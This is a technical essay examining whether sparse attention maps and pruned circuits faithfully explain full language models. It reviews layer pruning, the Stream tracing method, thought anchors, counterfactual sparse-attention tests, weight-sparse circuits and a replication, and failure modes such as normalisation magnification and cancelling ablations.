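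Sparse attention may also help more if every layer uses it. Meister and colleagues selected among vectors in which the encoder had already mixed information from different words. If all layers are sparse, an analyst can trace each vector back to the words that could have reached it, though there can still be many of them. With 12 heads per layer and two links per head, a token can draw on 24 other positions and itself, so two layers can connect it to as many as 25 × 25 = 625 words. Tracing also shows only that a word could have had an influence, because a head may read a vector without using what that word contributed to it.

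*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It studied a language model told not to say a certain word, and found that the amount of attention to the instruction didn't show whether the model would follow it. In the cases with the strongest pull towards the word, where most failures occurred, the word's mention in the instruction received 1.1% of the model's attention when it failed and 1.2% when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.6% either way. These figures are averages over all heads, so they could hide differences in a few of them.

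### Removing whole attention layers

*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the same input words matter after pruning, without using attention maps to identify them. The study removed up to 16 attention layers, starting with those that changed their input least, from five language models with 32 or 36 layers each: Mistral 7B, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B, and the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen-3. The eight datasets covered multiple-choice questions, yes/no questions, sentiment, and whether one sentence follows from another.

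They ranked the words in each prompt with LIME and Kernel SHAP, which delete various combinations of words and estimate each word's effect from the model's responses. They then compared the top 5, 10 and 20 words before and after pruning. For Mistral on a set of science questions, the lists were almost identical after one layer was removed, and they overlapped less as more layers were removed. Most other combinations of model, dataset and ranking method showed the same decline. The total was 68 of 80 combinations in the paper's tally by model, but 62 in its tally by task.

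Tropeano and colleagues also tested how well the rankings described each model, using two scores based on the model's confidence *m* in its original answer:

- Comprehensiveness is the average fall in confidence when the top-ranked words are removed: $m(\text{full text}) - m(\text{text without top words})$. Higher is better.
- Sufficiency is the average fall when only those words remain: $m(\text{full text}) - m(\text{top words only})$. Lower is better.

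They averaged the scores over the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens. If confidence is 0.9 on the full text, 0.3 without the top words and 0.8 with only the top words, comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. This sufficiency score is about words in a prompt, unlike the sufficiency claim for a sparse map, which is about links in a model.

By the paper's count, pruning made the explanations less faithful in 67 of 80 combinations. The effect appeared in every case for Mistral and both Qwen models, but in only half the cases for Llama-3. Accuracy was often a poor guide to it. After the removal of eight layers from Llama-2, accuracy on the yes/no questions fell only from 0.777 to 0.765, while LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.282 to 0.112. Llama-3's results on the same questions were erratic:

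| Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.823 | 0.336 | 0.116 |
| 16 | 0.807 | 0.373 | 0.110 |

Removing one layer made LIME's ranking much worse, but removing four, including that one, almost restored it. The first layer's absence alone therefore can't explain the drop, so either the layers interact or the measurement is unstable.

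Tropeano and colleagues also acknowledge that when pruning lowers a model's confidence in its answers, that confidence has less room to fall, which lowers both scores even if the model uses the same words. The explanations' agreement with the words human annotators had marked as relevant stayed fairly stable, so the explanations remained about as plausible as before.

For sparse maps, the overlap of top words is the more relevant result, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency test only whether a ranking describes the pruned model. A ranking could do that perfectly and still be wrong about the full model. The falling overlap suggests that two versions of a model can have similar accuracy but depend on different words.

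But the size of the effect doesn't carry over to masks on individual links. Removing an attention layer deletes all its links for every input, including the strongest ones and those to attention sinks. A mask may disturb the model much less, because it can keep the strongest links in each head and choose them separately for each prompt, but it can also disturb the model more by leaving far fewer links overall. Tropeano and colleagues also measured accuracy over whole datasets, which can stay constant while individual answers change. An analyst with a mask can instead check that the model gives the same answer to the same prompt. This stricter check rules out some of the changes Tropeano and colleagues observed, but a model can still reach the same answer from different words.

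## What does a mask found while the model runs establish?

Rosser and colleagues apply this stricter check. Their algorithm, Stream, searches for the sparsest mask with which a model still produces the same next two tokens on the same prompt. Stream is the first example of a technique they call Sparse Tracing, which uses fast approximations of attention to study texts too long for a full table of attention weights.

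### How Stream chooses the links

Stream adapts HiP attention, an algorithm designed for speed. It estimates each token's strongest links without scoring all of them. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) introduced the algorithm in *A Training-free Sub-quadratic Cost Transformer Model Serving Framework With Hierarchically Pruned Attention*.

Stream works with blocks of consecutive tokens. With 32 tokens per block, roughly a sentence, a text of 2,048 tokens has 64 blocks. In each head, the algorithm picks *k* blocks of keys for every block of queries:

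1. Divide the text into *k* equal stretches.
2. Cut each stretch in half, which gives 2*k* pieces.
3. Score each piece by its first block, skipping any that come after the queries. The score is the largest query-key product between any token in the query block and any token in that key block.
4. Keep the *k* pieces with the highest scores.
5. Repeat steps 2–4 until each piece is a single block.

With 64 blocks and *k* = 2, this takes five rounds and 20 block scores instead of 64. Doubling the text's length adds only one round per query block.

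The shortcut can miss strong links. In the first round of this example, one block's score determines whether the search keeps or discards a piece of 16 blocks. Lee and colleagues justify this by "attention locality", the tendency of neighbouring keys to have similar scores. In a head of Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the scores of two keys differed more the further apart the keys were. Assuming this pattern, they prove for *k* = 1 that the half whose centre token scores higher is more likely to contain the strongest key. Stream scores the first block of each piece, not the centre, so the proof doesn't directly apply. Locality may also be weakest where an analyst most needs it, such as when one relevant sentence sits in a long stretch of unrelated text.

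The search ignores value vectors, so it can keep links that contribute little to a head's output. It also gives every head *k* blocks, even a head that does nothing useful on the prompt.

Stream doesn't prune the first three layers. Lee and colleagues found that attention is much denser there and that pruning it can badly damage performance, and Rosser and colleagues confirmed the choice of three layers in their own tests. But every token can attend to every earlier token in those layers, so the vectors that reach the first pruned layer may already mix information from any earlier words, and the mask doesn't show which ones.

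### Does pruning affect the later masks?

A mask for layer 10 could come from the queries and keys of the full model, or from those of a model whose earlier layers Stream has already pruned. The paper doesn't state which, but its description implies the pruned model. Rosser and colleagues need only one pass through the model if they know *k*, and about log₂ *k* passes if they must search for it, so each pass must both find the masks and apply them, as HiP does.

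If earlier layers were already pruned when the mask was found, the map of a late layer shows which links were strongest in the pruned model. Different links may be strongest in the full model, because of the shift in later queries that Willette and colleagues found.

HiP's benchmark results suggest that the shift can be large in long texts. Lee and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on RULER with HiP active both while the model read the prompt and while it answered. At 4,000 tokens, accuracy was 95.7% with HiP and 95.5% with full attention. At 128,000 tokens, it was 21.1% with HiP and 77.0% with full attention. These scores don't show how much of the gap came from shifted queries and how much from links that HiP failed to keep.

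An analyst could avoid the problem by running the full model with FlashAttention, which computes exact attention without storing the whole table, and searching the model's queries and keys separately. The masks would then describe the full model's attention, but testing them would still require a pruned run.

### The two-token criterion

Rosser and colleagues look for the smallest *k* at which the pruned model generates two consecutive tokens that match the original output. They considered using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, but saw no clear point at which it becomes unacceptable.

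The paper defends matching only two tokens on the grounds that once *k* is large enough for them to match, the model typically recovers the entire output at any higher *k*. This makes a lucky match less likely, but the map comes from the smallest *k* that passes, where the match is most fragile.

The prompt also affects how demanding the criterion is. If the next two tokens belong to a number hidden far back in the text, the model has to retrieve it. In the middle of a calculation, the next two tokens may follow from the previous line. A mask that keeps only nearby links could then pass, even if it drops every distant link the model needs for the rest of its reasoning.

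### Thought anchors

The first case study concerns reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before they answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, argue that a few sentences in a trace, often ones that make a plan or reconsider an earlier step, have an outsized influence on the rest. They call these sentences thought anchors. They studied 20 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten maths problems, using three measures:

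- Resampling: the model continues the trace 100 times with a given sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. If the final answers differ, the sentence matters.
- Receiver heads: some heads concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. A sentence's score is the average attention it receives from later sentences in these heads.
- Attention suppression: the researchers block all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measure how much the model's predictions for each later sentence change.

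The resampling measure counts only continuations in which the replacement sentence $T_i$ differs in meaning from the original sentence $S_i$:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

Here *A* is the final answer with the original sentence, *A′* is the final answer with a replacement, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ (0 if they are identical).

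One problem asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first counted five digits of four bits each and got 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading zero doesn't count. In resampling, the turning point was a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal first, after which the model became much more likely to answer correctly.

Resampling and attention suppression are causal measures, because the researchers change something and observe the effect. Receiver-head scores only record where attention goes. They correlate weakly with the causal measures (average rank correlations of 0.22 for resampling and 0.19 for suppression). The two causal measures also correlate weakly with each other (0.20), partly because resampling includes indirect effects and suppression is meant to isolate direct ones. Bogdan and colleagues add that a sentence's position in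 the trace affects its receiver-head score, and that suppression puts the model in a situation unlike its training.

Removing the 512 receiver heads, those with the most concentrated attention among the model's 1,920 heads, reduced accuracy from 64% to 28%. Removing 512 other heads from the same layers reduced it to 37%. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter more than others, but the experiment doesn't show that the sentences they attend to are the important ones.

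### What Stream preserved in reasoning traces

Rosser and colleagues compared Stream only with the receiver-head measure, the one that isn't causal. They used a smaller model from the same family, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and blocks of 32 tokens instead of sentences. In traces of 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens, Stream pruned 97–99% of the links and still reproduced two tokens. The blocks that received the most attention in the full pattern remained visible in the masks, which used 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory.

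At 10,000 tokens, there are 313 blocks, so keeping 1% of the links leaves each block of queries with about three blocks of keys. The percentages presumably describe only the heads that Stream prunes, because the model has 28 layers and three dense layers would account for about 11% of all its links.

It isn't surprising that the peaks survive, because Stream keeps the blocks with the highest query-key scores and a peak is a block to which many later tokens attend strongly. If the masks come from a pruned run, the peaks' survival is some evidence that pruning didn't redirect these heads. But it can't show that the peaks influence the answer. To test that, Rosser and colleagues would have to resample or suppress the blocks that Stream highlights.

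The kinds of text at the peaks also only partly matched those in the earlier study. The problem statement and the final answer consistently attracted the most attention, which Rosser and colleagues attribute to attention sinks at the start and strong attention to nearby text at the end. Planning, expressions of uncertainty and self-checking stood out in longer traces, as in Bogdan and colleagues' results, but calculations dominated in shorter ones. Different heads qualified as receiver heads at different trace lengths, and Rosser and colleagues call for more research on this.

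### Retrieving a hidden fact

The second case study used Gemma 3 1B and a "needle in a haystack" task from RULER, in which the model must find one fact (the needle) in a long text. At lengths of 1,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, Stream discarded 90–96% of the links and the model still retrieved two tokens of the needle. In the head that Rosser and colleagues display, the link to the needle is clearly visible.

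To trace how information from the needle reached the answer, the researchers compared two masks on a 1,000-token prompt with the needle about halfway through. The model retrieved the needle with *k* = 6 but not with *k* = 3. They subtracted the smaller mask from the larger one in every head and traced what remained. The needle's information appeared to reach the output along two routes, one through blocks 18 and 19 and the other through the last few blocks.

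This comparison is more informative than a single mask because it includes a failure. Something in the larger mask made the difference. But the subtraction doesn't isolate the links responsible, for two reasons:

- It removes links that appear in both masks, even if retrieval depends on them. Suppose the needle's information travels to block 18 and then to the output. If the first link is in both masks and only the second is new, the subtraction shows half the route.
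- It keeps new links that do nothing. Going from three blocks to six gives every head up to three more, whether or not the head helps with retrieval.

The smaller mask also needn't be a subset of the larger one, because the search starts from three stretches of text in one case and six in the other, and later layers may receive different inputs. Rosser and colleagues could find the links that matter by taking those found only in the larger mask and adding them to the smaller one a few at a time.

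This map is also less sparse than the overall figures suggest. A 1,000-token text has 32 blocks, and since tokens can't attend to later ones, there are 528 possible pairs of blocks. With *k* = 6, each head can keep up to 177 of them, or about a third.

With *k* fixed, pruning becomes heavier as the text goes on. If *k* is 6, the tenth block can keep six of ten blocks, but the 250th, about 8,000 tokens into the text, can keep only six of 250. Rosser and colleagues say this is why Stream weakened retrieval towards the end of longer texts, with failures above 8,000 tokens at many settings. They suggest letting *k* vary with position. The sparsity at which the failures begin is unclear because the paper describes larger values of its sparsity setting as heavier pruning, but in its formula larger values increase *k* and so make pruning lighter.

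### What the masks show about the four claims

Stream's masks support the narrow claim that, on one prompt, the kept links are sufficient to produce two tokens of the original output if the first three layers stay dense and the MLPs keep running.

Stream's masks don't show that the full model relies on the links they keep, because Stream never removes a kept link from the full model. A strong query-key score is some evidence that the full model uses a link, and it is better evidence than an optimiser picking the link only because it preserved the output. Stream also leaves every head in place, so it is less likely to activate backup heads than isolating a circuit is. But the scores probably come from the pruned run, and a head can attend strongly to a token without affecting the answer. A direct test would be to block the link to the needle in the full model and see whether the model still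 answers correctly.

The exclusion claim has even less support. The pruned model doesn't need the dropped links for two tokens, but the full model may still use them for those tokens, as in the Twins example, or for later ones.

To support the same-role claim, Rosser and colleagues would need to compare what each head writes in the pruned and full runs, which they don't report doing.

The paper says that Stream "makes no causal claims" and lists the missing MLPs and residual connections among its limitations. Some of its other wording is causal, however. For example, it says that subtracting the masks isolates the connections that enable retrieval. The experiment supports that claim only for the extra links as a group, in the pruned model.

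### Comparing sparse and dense runs of one model

In *Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Ren, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a piece of text has the same influence on a pruned model as on the full one. They used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on two tasks: looking up a value in a long list (SCBench-KV) and judging whether evidence supports a scientific claim (SciFact). Like Stream, their method keeps the highest-scoring blocks, in this case blocks of 128 tokens.

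They inserted three short passages, or cards, into each prompt. The gold card contained the label of the correct answer, the poison card the label of a wrong answer, and the benign card only filler. The cards differed in a single token, and the researchers averaged over all six orders of the cards. They measured how far the model leaned towards the wrong answer:

$$M = \log p(\text{wrong answer}) - \log p(\text{correct answer})$$

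In the sparse run, they forced the mask to include either the poison card or the benign one, and took the difference in *M* between the two cases as the poison label's influence. In the dense run, every card was visible, and they replaced the poison label with filler instead. The main result, Δ, is the sparse influence minus the dense influence, so a positive Δ means the poison label has more influence in the sparse run.

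| Model and task | 25% of blocks dropped | 50% dropped | 75% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, SCBench-KV | −0.31 | +0.16 | +0.93 |
| Llama, SCBench-KV | −0.73 | −0.70 | −0.60 |
| Qwen3, SciFact | +0.19 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Llama, SciFact | −0.53 | −0.46 | −0.29 |

The largest change is about a fifth of the poison label's influence in the dense run of Qwen3 on SCBench-KV, which was 4.48. Influence increased in some settings and decreased in others, and the last two values for Qwen3 on SciFact are compatible with no change. Ren and colleagues had planned three tests for a uniform direction across settings and found none in any of them. They describe the breakdown by model and task as exploratory.

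The selector's choices didn't predict these changes. With Qwen3 on SCBench-KV and 25% of blocks dropped, the selector chose the label-bearing block 99.4% of the time without intervention, yet the poison label had less influence than in the dense run. The map can therefore include a block almost every time without showing how much the block's influence has changed.

Ren and colleagues attribute the weaker influence to lost links with other blocks, through which the label also affects the answer. As evidence, they cut the card's block off from every other block, and its influence fell to zero. But that result was inevitable, because a block can't affect the answer if no other token can read it. It doesn't show that lost links caused the smaller changes in the table.

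Another weakness of the design is that the forced masks hide the gold card in the sparse run, while it is visible in the dense run. Some of Δ may therefore come from removing the correct label, which would otherwise compete with the wrong one, rather than from pruning in general.

Two further experiments gave more consistent results. When the cards contained real evidence instead of a single label, all eight estimates of Δ were negative, down to −2.15, though each came from only 16 items and one was compatible with zero. In a test on SciFact, Ren and colleagues discarded entries from the key-value cache, which made Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B less susceptible to misleading passages in all eight settings, by 1 to 16 percentage points.

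Stream usually prunes far more than the 25–75% in these experiments. Its two-token criterion could easily miss such changes, because a passage can gain or lose a lot of influence without changing which token the model ranks first.

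## Can a pruned model give the right answers by a different mechanism?

Stream ranks links by a fixed rule and then checks the output. Many other methods for finding circuits use an optimiser to search for a combination that gives the right answers with few parts. The resulting circuit is often small and easy to read, but the search doesn't require its parts to work together as they do in the full model. The optimiser may therefore find a combination that reaches the same answers by a mechanism the full model doesn't use.

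The circuits that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published in November 2025 are a useful case. The team offers several kinds of evidence for them, and another researcher has since repeated the work and looked at what pruning did to the models.

### Training with few weights, then pruning

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to every channel of the residual stream (a channel is one number in a token's vector), and a single concept often spreads over many channels. Gao and colleagues reasoned that neurons with only a few connections couldn't spread concepts so widely. They trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training.

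This makes the weights sparse, not the attention, so a head can still attend to every earlier token. The team then prunes the trained model down to a circuit for one task, which is the step that matters for sparse maps.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because the code that follows depends on the type.

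The units they prune, called nodes, are very small: a neuron, one number in a head's query, key or value, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a single residual channel. Each node *i* gets an adjustable number $\tau_i$ that decides whether it keeps its real activation $x_i$ or stays frozen at its average over the training text, $\bar x_i$:

$$\tilde x_i = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } \tau_i > 0 \\ \bar x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

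The optimiser adjusts these numbers to minimise

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{number of nodes kept}$$

where λ sets the price of a node. The same nodes stay or go for every token and every prompt in the task. The aim is the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss, usually 0.15, which means that the right token gets a probability of about $e^{-0.15} \approx 0.86$ (a geometric average). Finally, because the pruned models often express too much or too little confidence, the team rescales and shifts their output scores. They say it's unclear whether this last step is principled.

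### Gao and colleagues' evidence

At the same task loss, circuits in the weight-sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Some of that difference may come from measuring circuit size by connections, since any group of nodes in a sparse model has fewer connections among its members.

The circuits are also simple enough to follow by hand. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another encodes its type, with a positive value for double and a negative value for single. A head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the mark's type to the last token, where the type determines which mark closes the string.

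Their best evidence comes from a task in which the model must close a list with one bracket or two. According to their circuit, a head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If the model works this way, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close only one bracket. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it close a flat list with two. Both predictions held. The long-list failure also occurred in the model before pruning, so the circuit had helped them predict a failure of the full model that the task's own prompts could not reveal.

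Even this circuit leaves out a second attention layer, which amplifies the averaged signal in the full model. To simplify the description, Gao and colleagues removed that layer's contribution and scaled up the first layer's by hand. They checked that the two signals are nearly proportional, so the omission is probably harmless here, but they warn that rescaling can hide other computations when researchers use it freely.

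Gao and colleagues don't claim that their circuits are fully faithful. A stricter test replaces each removed node with values it takes on other texts, instead of its average, and in early experiments this test was much harder to pass. They still defend using averages. They accept that freezing many nodes puts the model in a state it never normally reaches, but argue that this should damage performance far more often than improve it, so a circuit that still performs well is unlikely to do so by accident. The replication gives reasons to doubt this argument.

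### The replication

In a post on the forum LessWrong, jacob_drori, in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work during a fellowship at Anthropic. The models had two layers and learned from simple children's stories instead of code. There were three tasks:

- Pronouns: complete "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she".
- Names: complete "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". The pronoun refers to the first person, as in Wang and colleagues' task.
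- Questions: choose a question mark or a full stop at the end of a sentence.

Gao and colleagues' main result largely held up. In the first two tasks, the weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss, even when measured in nodes instead of connections. In the third, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

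The next question was whether the circuits were faithful to the full model, which here is the weight-sparse model before pruning. Any difference between a circuit and that model therefore comes from pruning alone.

Pruning can produce a circuit for a task the full model doesn't do. jacob_drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No sensible story continues "when leo went to the woods, is". Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which means a probability of about 95% for the assigned word. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

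The nonsense circuit probably draws on real signals, since the model has to distinguish male from female names to choose pronouns. Pruning could leave those signals in place and remove whatever normally keeps them from making "is" or "when" more likely. But there's no reason for the full model to perform this task, so a low loss doesn't show that pruning has found an existing mechanism. The real task needed only a third as many nodes, which is some reassurance. But without a matching nonsense task, an analyst wouldn't know whether 30 nodes was suspiciously many.

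In one circuit for the ordinary pronoun task, all the attention nodes belonged to a single head. That head attends strongly from the last token to the name in the full model, but it attends equally to every token in the pruned model.

The circuit contains none of the head's query or key nodes, so every token gets the same score and the softmax gives them equal weights. The head still delivers the right information because the circuit keeps only value nodes that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. An average over the whole text therefore contains little except the name.

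Suppose the text has seven tokens and the name's value is *v*. If the full model's head puts 90% of its weight on the name, it reads 0.9*v*. The pruned head weights all seven tokens equally, so it reads *v*/7, or about 0.14*v*, which is a weaker signal with the same content. This shortcut wouldn't work in the full model, presumably because its value vectors also carry information about the other six tokens, which an equal average would mix in.

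An analyst who had only the circuit would describe the head as averaging over the text, but in the full model the head finds a name and reads from it. The attention patterns therefore contradict the claim that the head plays the same role in both. The difference also goes against the usual expectation that pruning makes attention more selective.

Removing some nodes changes the inputs to those that remain, which can change their activations. The replication compared activations before and after pruning and found three clear cases of nodes changing their meaning.

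| Node | In the pruned model | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Early node, names task | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Attention output, names task | At the last token, its sign gives the first person's gender | At the last token, it doesn't depend on the first name |
| MLP output, questions task | Negative on questions, near zero otherwise | At the last token, it doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question |

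The first change is probably the least serious. The baseline has shifted, but in both models the node's value seems to be higher for male names than for female ones, so later layers could still use the difference. The other two changes are worse because the pruned model uses those nodes to choose the answer, while in the full model they don't carry the necessary information at the position where the model chooses. The labels "gender of the first person" and "question detector" would therefore describe only the pruned model.

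### Different circuits from the same model

The last experiment in the replication tested what happens on new prompts. In the names task, all the prompts used for pruning contained one male and one female name. Two rules then give the same answers:

- The good rule: use the pronoun that matches the first name.
- The bad rule: use the pronoun that doesn't match the second name.

The good rule and the bad rule give different answers when both people have the same gender. For "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the good rule gives "him" and the bad rule gives "her".

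jacob_drori pruned one model 100 times, changing only the random starting values of the mask and the order of the data. Of these runs, 77 reached a loss below 0.15 on the original kind of prompt. Many of them then gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they had found only the bad rule. The full model scored 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender ones.

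The post concludes that the full model must have been using the good rule. This is right about the model's main behaviour, since the bad rule alone would have put it near zero too. But a model that used only the first name should do about equally well on both kinds of prompt, so the drop from 0.89 to 0.81 may mean that the second name also has a small influence. If so, pruning sometimes kept a minor signal and dropped the major one, rather than inventing a mechanism. An analyst would still get a false account of why the full model usually gets the answer right.

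Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would rule out the bad rule, but only someone who already knows about both rules would know to add them. An easier precaution is to run the search several times. If different runs find circuits that disagree on new inputs, at most one kind of circuit can match the full model on those inputs, and the loss on the original prompts can't be used to tell which, if any, does.

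### Does zero ablation explain these failures?

Gao and colleagues froze removed nodes at their average values (mean ablation), but the replication set them to zero (zero ablation). Its author switched early on because zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits for the same loss, but later regretted it. Mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though it would have taken about 100 nodes for something as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Another researcher, commenting under the post, was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits and said their team had generally found the opposite.

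The choice of ablation matters because it changes what the experiment tests. Discussing their work on circuit evaluation, Miller and colleagues explain that replacing activations with their averages over task prompts leaves the general context intact, so the circuit only has to complete the task. Zero ablation removes that context too. They agree that averages over ordinary web text should behave much like zeros. Gao and colleagues took their averages over general training text, so the gap between the two methods may be smaller than it appears.

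At least one of the failures doesn't depend on zeros. If an optimiser freezes a head's keys at their averages, attention becomes uniform in the same way, assuming the model adds no separate position signal to the scores. The replication didn't test whether an optimiser using averages would do this.

These experiments don't show that Gao and colleagues' circuits are wrong. The models, texts, tasks and ablation all differ, and the bracket circuit passed a test on new inputs that the bad-rule circuits would have failed. jacob_drori blames the pruning algorithm and says we can learn little from the results about sparse training itself. More broadly, a smaller circuit with a lower loss isn't necessarily a better explanation. Switching to zero ablation reduced both size and loss, but may have made the circuits less faithful.

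### How normalisation can magnify a small remainder

A pruned model can contain only a fraction of the original signal and still give an equally confident answer. Transformers rescale each token's vector before every layer and again before the output. A common version of this step, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the typical size of its entries:

$$\text{norm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}}$$

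Here *d* is the number of entries in the vector. If pruning reduces the vector's overall magnitude, the model divides by a smaller number, which magnifies whatever remains.

Take an invented example with ten nodes that each add 0.5 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 5. The rest of the vector, at right angles to that direction, has length 10. After normalisation, the signal for the right answer is proportional to

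$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{5^2 + 10^2}} \approx 0.45$$

Now suppose pruning keeps just one of the ten nodes and also shrinks the rest of the vector to length 1:

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.45$$

The output is the same, although nine-tenths of the signal is gone. If the pruned model had used the full model's divisor, its output would have been about 0.045. An analyst looking at the pruned model would see one node doing the whole job. In the full model, that node has the same role but does only a tenth of the job.

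The replication found that the vectors entering the final normalisation were indeed shorter after pruning. To stop the magnification, its author ran the full model first, saved its divisors and used them in the pruned model. The circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, which suggests that magnification accounted for a good part of their small size.

However, larger circuits were not always more faithful. With saved divisors, circuits from the bigger of two models did better on same-gender prompts, but circuits from the smaller model did worse. The author found this surprising and couldn't rule out an unlucky choice of settings, because all 100 runs for each model used the same tuned values.

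Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, uses a related safeguard for image classifiers. If *s* is the pruned model's own divisor and $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the full model's on the same image, the circuit divides by

$$\max(s_{\text{clean}},\ s)$$

This limit prevents the model from magnifying a vector but still allows it to scale one down. Without the limit, circuits from some models lost far more accuracy in reproducing their model's decisions than circuits from others, which distorted comparisons of size.

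Zhang also rewards a circuit for agreeing with the full model's decisions, whereas Gao and colleagues reward it for giving the right answer. The full model is sometimes wrong, and a circuit that corrects its mistakes is a less accurate account of it. Zhang's objective would also rule out circuits that perform the nonsense task, because the full model doesn't complete "when leo went to the woods," with "is". It wouldn't rule out the bad pronoun rule, because that rule mostly agrees with the model on opposite-gender prompts.

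### How removed parts can cancel

Even if the divisors stay fixed, the optimiser can remove parts whose effects offset each other. Suppose three parts contribute to the score for the right answer. On the usual prompts, A adds 2, B adds 3 and C subtracts 3. The total is 2, which A also gives alone, so the optimiser keeps A and removes B and C. If C subtracts only 1 on a new kind of prompt, and A and B contribute the same as before, the full model's score rises to 4 while the pruned model's stays at 2.

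| Parts left active | Usual prompts | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (the full model) | +2 | +4 |
| A (the circuit) | +2 | +2 |
| B and C (the full model without the circuit) | 0 | +2 |
| A and B | +5 | +5 |
| A and C | −1 | +1 |

On the usual prompts, the circuit matches the full model exactly, so it is sufficient. Deleting the circuit from the full model removes A and lowers the score to 0, so the full model also relies on the circuit. But on the new prompt, the full model scores 4 and the circuit still scores 2. If C's contribution had instead become −6, the full model would have scored −1 and answered wrongly, while the circuit would have predicted a correct answer.

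Removing only one of the two dropped parts, B or C, reveals the problem. The score then moves away from 2, as in the last two rows, which wouldn't happen if B and C were irrelevant. Mean ablation doesn't reveal it, because B and C still cancel when frozen at their averages of +3 and −3, and the circuit still scores 2 on both prompts. Fixing the divisor doesn't reveal it either, because the cancellation happens in the sum.

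Another commenter on jacob_drori's post reports seeing this in work that splits a model's weights into simple components. The commenter says that with enough nodes to choose from, a search can produce almost any output while keeping very few, by removing sets of important nodes whose effects offset each other. The commenter's remedy is to vary which of the dropped nodes are actually missing, either at random or by having an adversary pick the most damaging set.

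The weak point in Gao and colleagues' defence of averages is that the optimiser doesn't remove nodes at random. They are probably right that a random disturbance to a model usually makes its answers worse, but the optimiser favours the rare sets of removals that improve the score. With only 40 removable parts, it has about a trillion possible sets to choose from. The fact that most of them do damage doesn't show that the one it chooses is faithful.

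### Simplified attention on unfamiliar inputs

The failure on same-gender prompts is an instance of something that researchers had already seen without any optimised pruning. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, simplified the attention of small transformers in ways that analysts commonly use, and compared the simplified and original models on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They tried three methods:

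- Fewer dimensions: find the directions along which keys and queries vary most, using singular value decomposition, and discard the others.
- Clustering: sort the keys and queries into groups and replace each one with its group's centre.
- One-hot attention: give all the weight to the single link with the highest score.

The researchers fitted the first two masks to 1,000 training sequences. The third needs no data and is the strictest mask possible, with one link per token in the head.

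Friedman and colleagues' main task was to close nested brackets of 20 types, as in "( [ ] { } )". Training examples went up to ten levels deep. A two-layer model with one head per layer solved the task with a method resembling an algorithm a person might write. The first head computes each position's nesting depth, and the second attends to the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The researchers simplified the second head.

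On familiar arrangements of brackets, reducing a model's keys and queries from 32 dimensions to four left nearly all its predictions unchanged. On new arrangements, the original model still got almost everything right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Simplifying the model by clustering had the same effect.

When the simplified head made errors, it tended to attend to a bracket whose depth was wrong by an even number. Matching brackets always have an even number of tokens between them, so whether a depth is odd or even is a prominent feature of the keys and queries. The simplified versions kept this feature but represented the exact depth less precisely. That was enough on familiar text, so an analyst who looked only at the strongest dimensions could have concluded from the near-perfect match there that the model didn't need the others.

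One-hot attention failed in the opposite direction. It matched the original model well even on new arrangements, but it did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where the original got about 75% right. At those depths, the original head sometimes gives the right bracket the most weight, but the model still answers wrongly because the head also gives weight to other brackets. One-hot attention removes those other links, which prevents the mistake. A map with only the strongest link would show attention on the right bracket but not the cause of the error.

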